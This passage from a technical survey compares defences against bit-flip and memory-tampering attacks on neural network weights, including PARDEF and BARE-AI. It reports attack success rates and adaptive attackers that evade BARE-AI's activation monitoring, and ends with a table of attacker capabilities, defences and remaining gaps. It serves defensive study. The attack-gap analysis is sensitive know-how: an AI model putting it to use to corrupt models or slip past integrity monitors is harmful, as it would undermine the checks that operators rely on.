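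Duan and colleagues tested attackers who took all of these parts into account at once. On the undefended networks, the corresponding attacks turned between 20% and 93% of correct answers wrong:

| Attack | Kind of change | Correct answers that became wrong with PARDEF |
|---|---|---|
| Joint-ProFlip | 50 bit flips | 42% to 50% |
| Joint-P3A | five whole channels | 49% to 70% |
| Joint-APA | small changes to many weights | 10% to 24% |

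These tests are thorough by the standards of this field, but the remaining damage is severe. PARDEF is designed not to load a model with a block it can't repair, which means many of these attacks would have stopped the model from loading. The success rates presumably come from running the damaged networks anyway.

A digital signature would protect better than PARDEF against changes made before the model is loaded. PARDEF has to start from a clean model, and a developer who has one can sign it so that the machine would reject any altered file. Unlike a signature, PARDEF can repair some damage without a clean copy. It isn't meant for changes made after loading. When Duan and colleagues made 75 flips at that stage, 68% to 75% of correct answers became wrong, compared with 44% to 49% for the same number of flips before loading.

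**BARE-AI** looks for the effects of an attack instead of comparing the weights with the originals. For each layer, its counters record statistics such as the share of activations close to zero and the spread of their values. A small classifier compares these statistics with a profile of the intact model. The overhead doesn't grow with the number of bit flips, and in principle the method could detect a damaged bias or a calculation error that a check on the weights would miss.

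The detection rates come from a software emulation that combines three classifiers, but the overhead figures are for the chip design, which uses a much smaller network with layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons.

In *BARE-AI*, Rahaman and colleagues report detecting 95% to 98% of exponent flips but only 70% to 75% of mantissa flips, which do less damage. With very few random flips, the false alarm rate was 2.9% to 4.2%. If that rate applies to each input, a service with 100,000 inputs a day would get about 2,900 to 4,200 false alarms daily.

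The adaptive attackers in these tests knew which statistics BARE-AI monitors and tried to keep them normal. That is a better test than ObfusBFA's, but the same team designed both the attacks and the defence. Tramèr and colleagues' results are a reason to wait for other researchers to try to break the defence. An attack on a single image, like TA-LBF, should be especially hard to detect by monitoring these statistics.

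To repair a layer, BARE-AI resets unusually large or small weights to the layer's average. This raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.1% to 67.4%, close to its original 69.8%. It raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy only from 22% to 27%, compared with 67.3% before the attack, because the average differs from the original weights.

### Matching defences to attackers

With an exact check, defenders don't need to predict which weights an attacker will choose. Attack analysis is more useful for deciding what the check must cover and when it must run. CoarseHammer is a reason to include the biases, and attacks on compiled code are a reason to include the program, but no single defence covers every kind of attacker access.

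| What the attacker can do | Defence that addresses it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model file in storage or in transit | signature check at loading | changes after loading; theft of the signing key |
| Train or supply the model | tests on known inputs; for face recognition, Khan and colleagues' two-layer check | backdoors with unknown triggers, which a valid signature doesn't rule out |
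| Flip scattered single bits in memory | ECC | several flips in one block |
| Flip chosen bits in the weights | keyed tags on every group, with a clean copy for repair | wrong answers before the next check |
| Flip any bit of the biases, normalisation values or scale factors | the same tags, or three copies with a majority vote | tools that check only the int8 weights |
| Flip bits in compiled code or libraries | BitShield for compiled models; hashes of libraries and control code | flips between checks, or in the checking code itself |
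| Change entries in a language model's block table | a second record of which blocks belong to each request | changes to the cached numbers |
| Disturb a weight only while the chip reads it | a checker between the memory and the arithmetic units | faults after the checker |
| Take over the whole machine | IOMMU and ECC to make a takeover harder; keys in a trusted execution environment | checks that the attacker can switch off |
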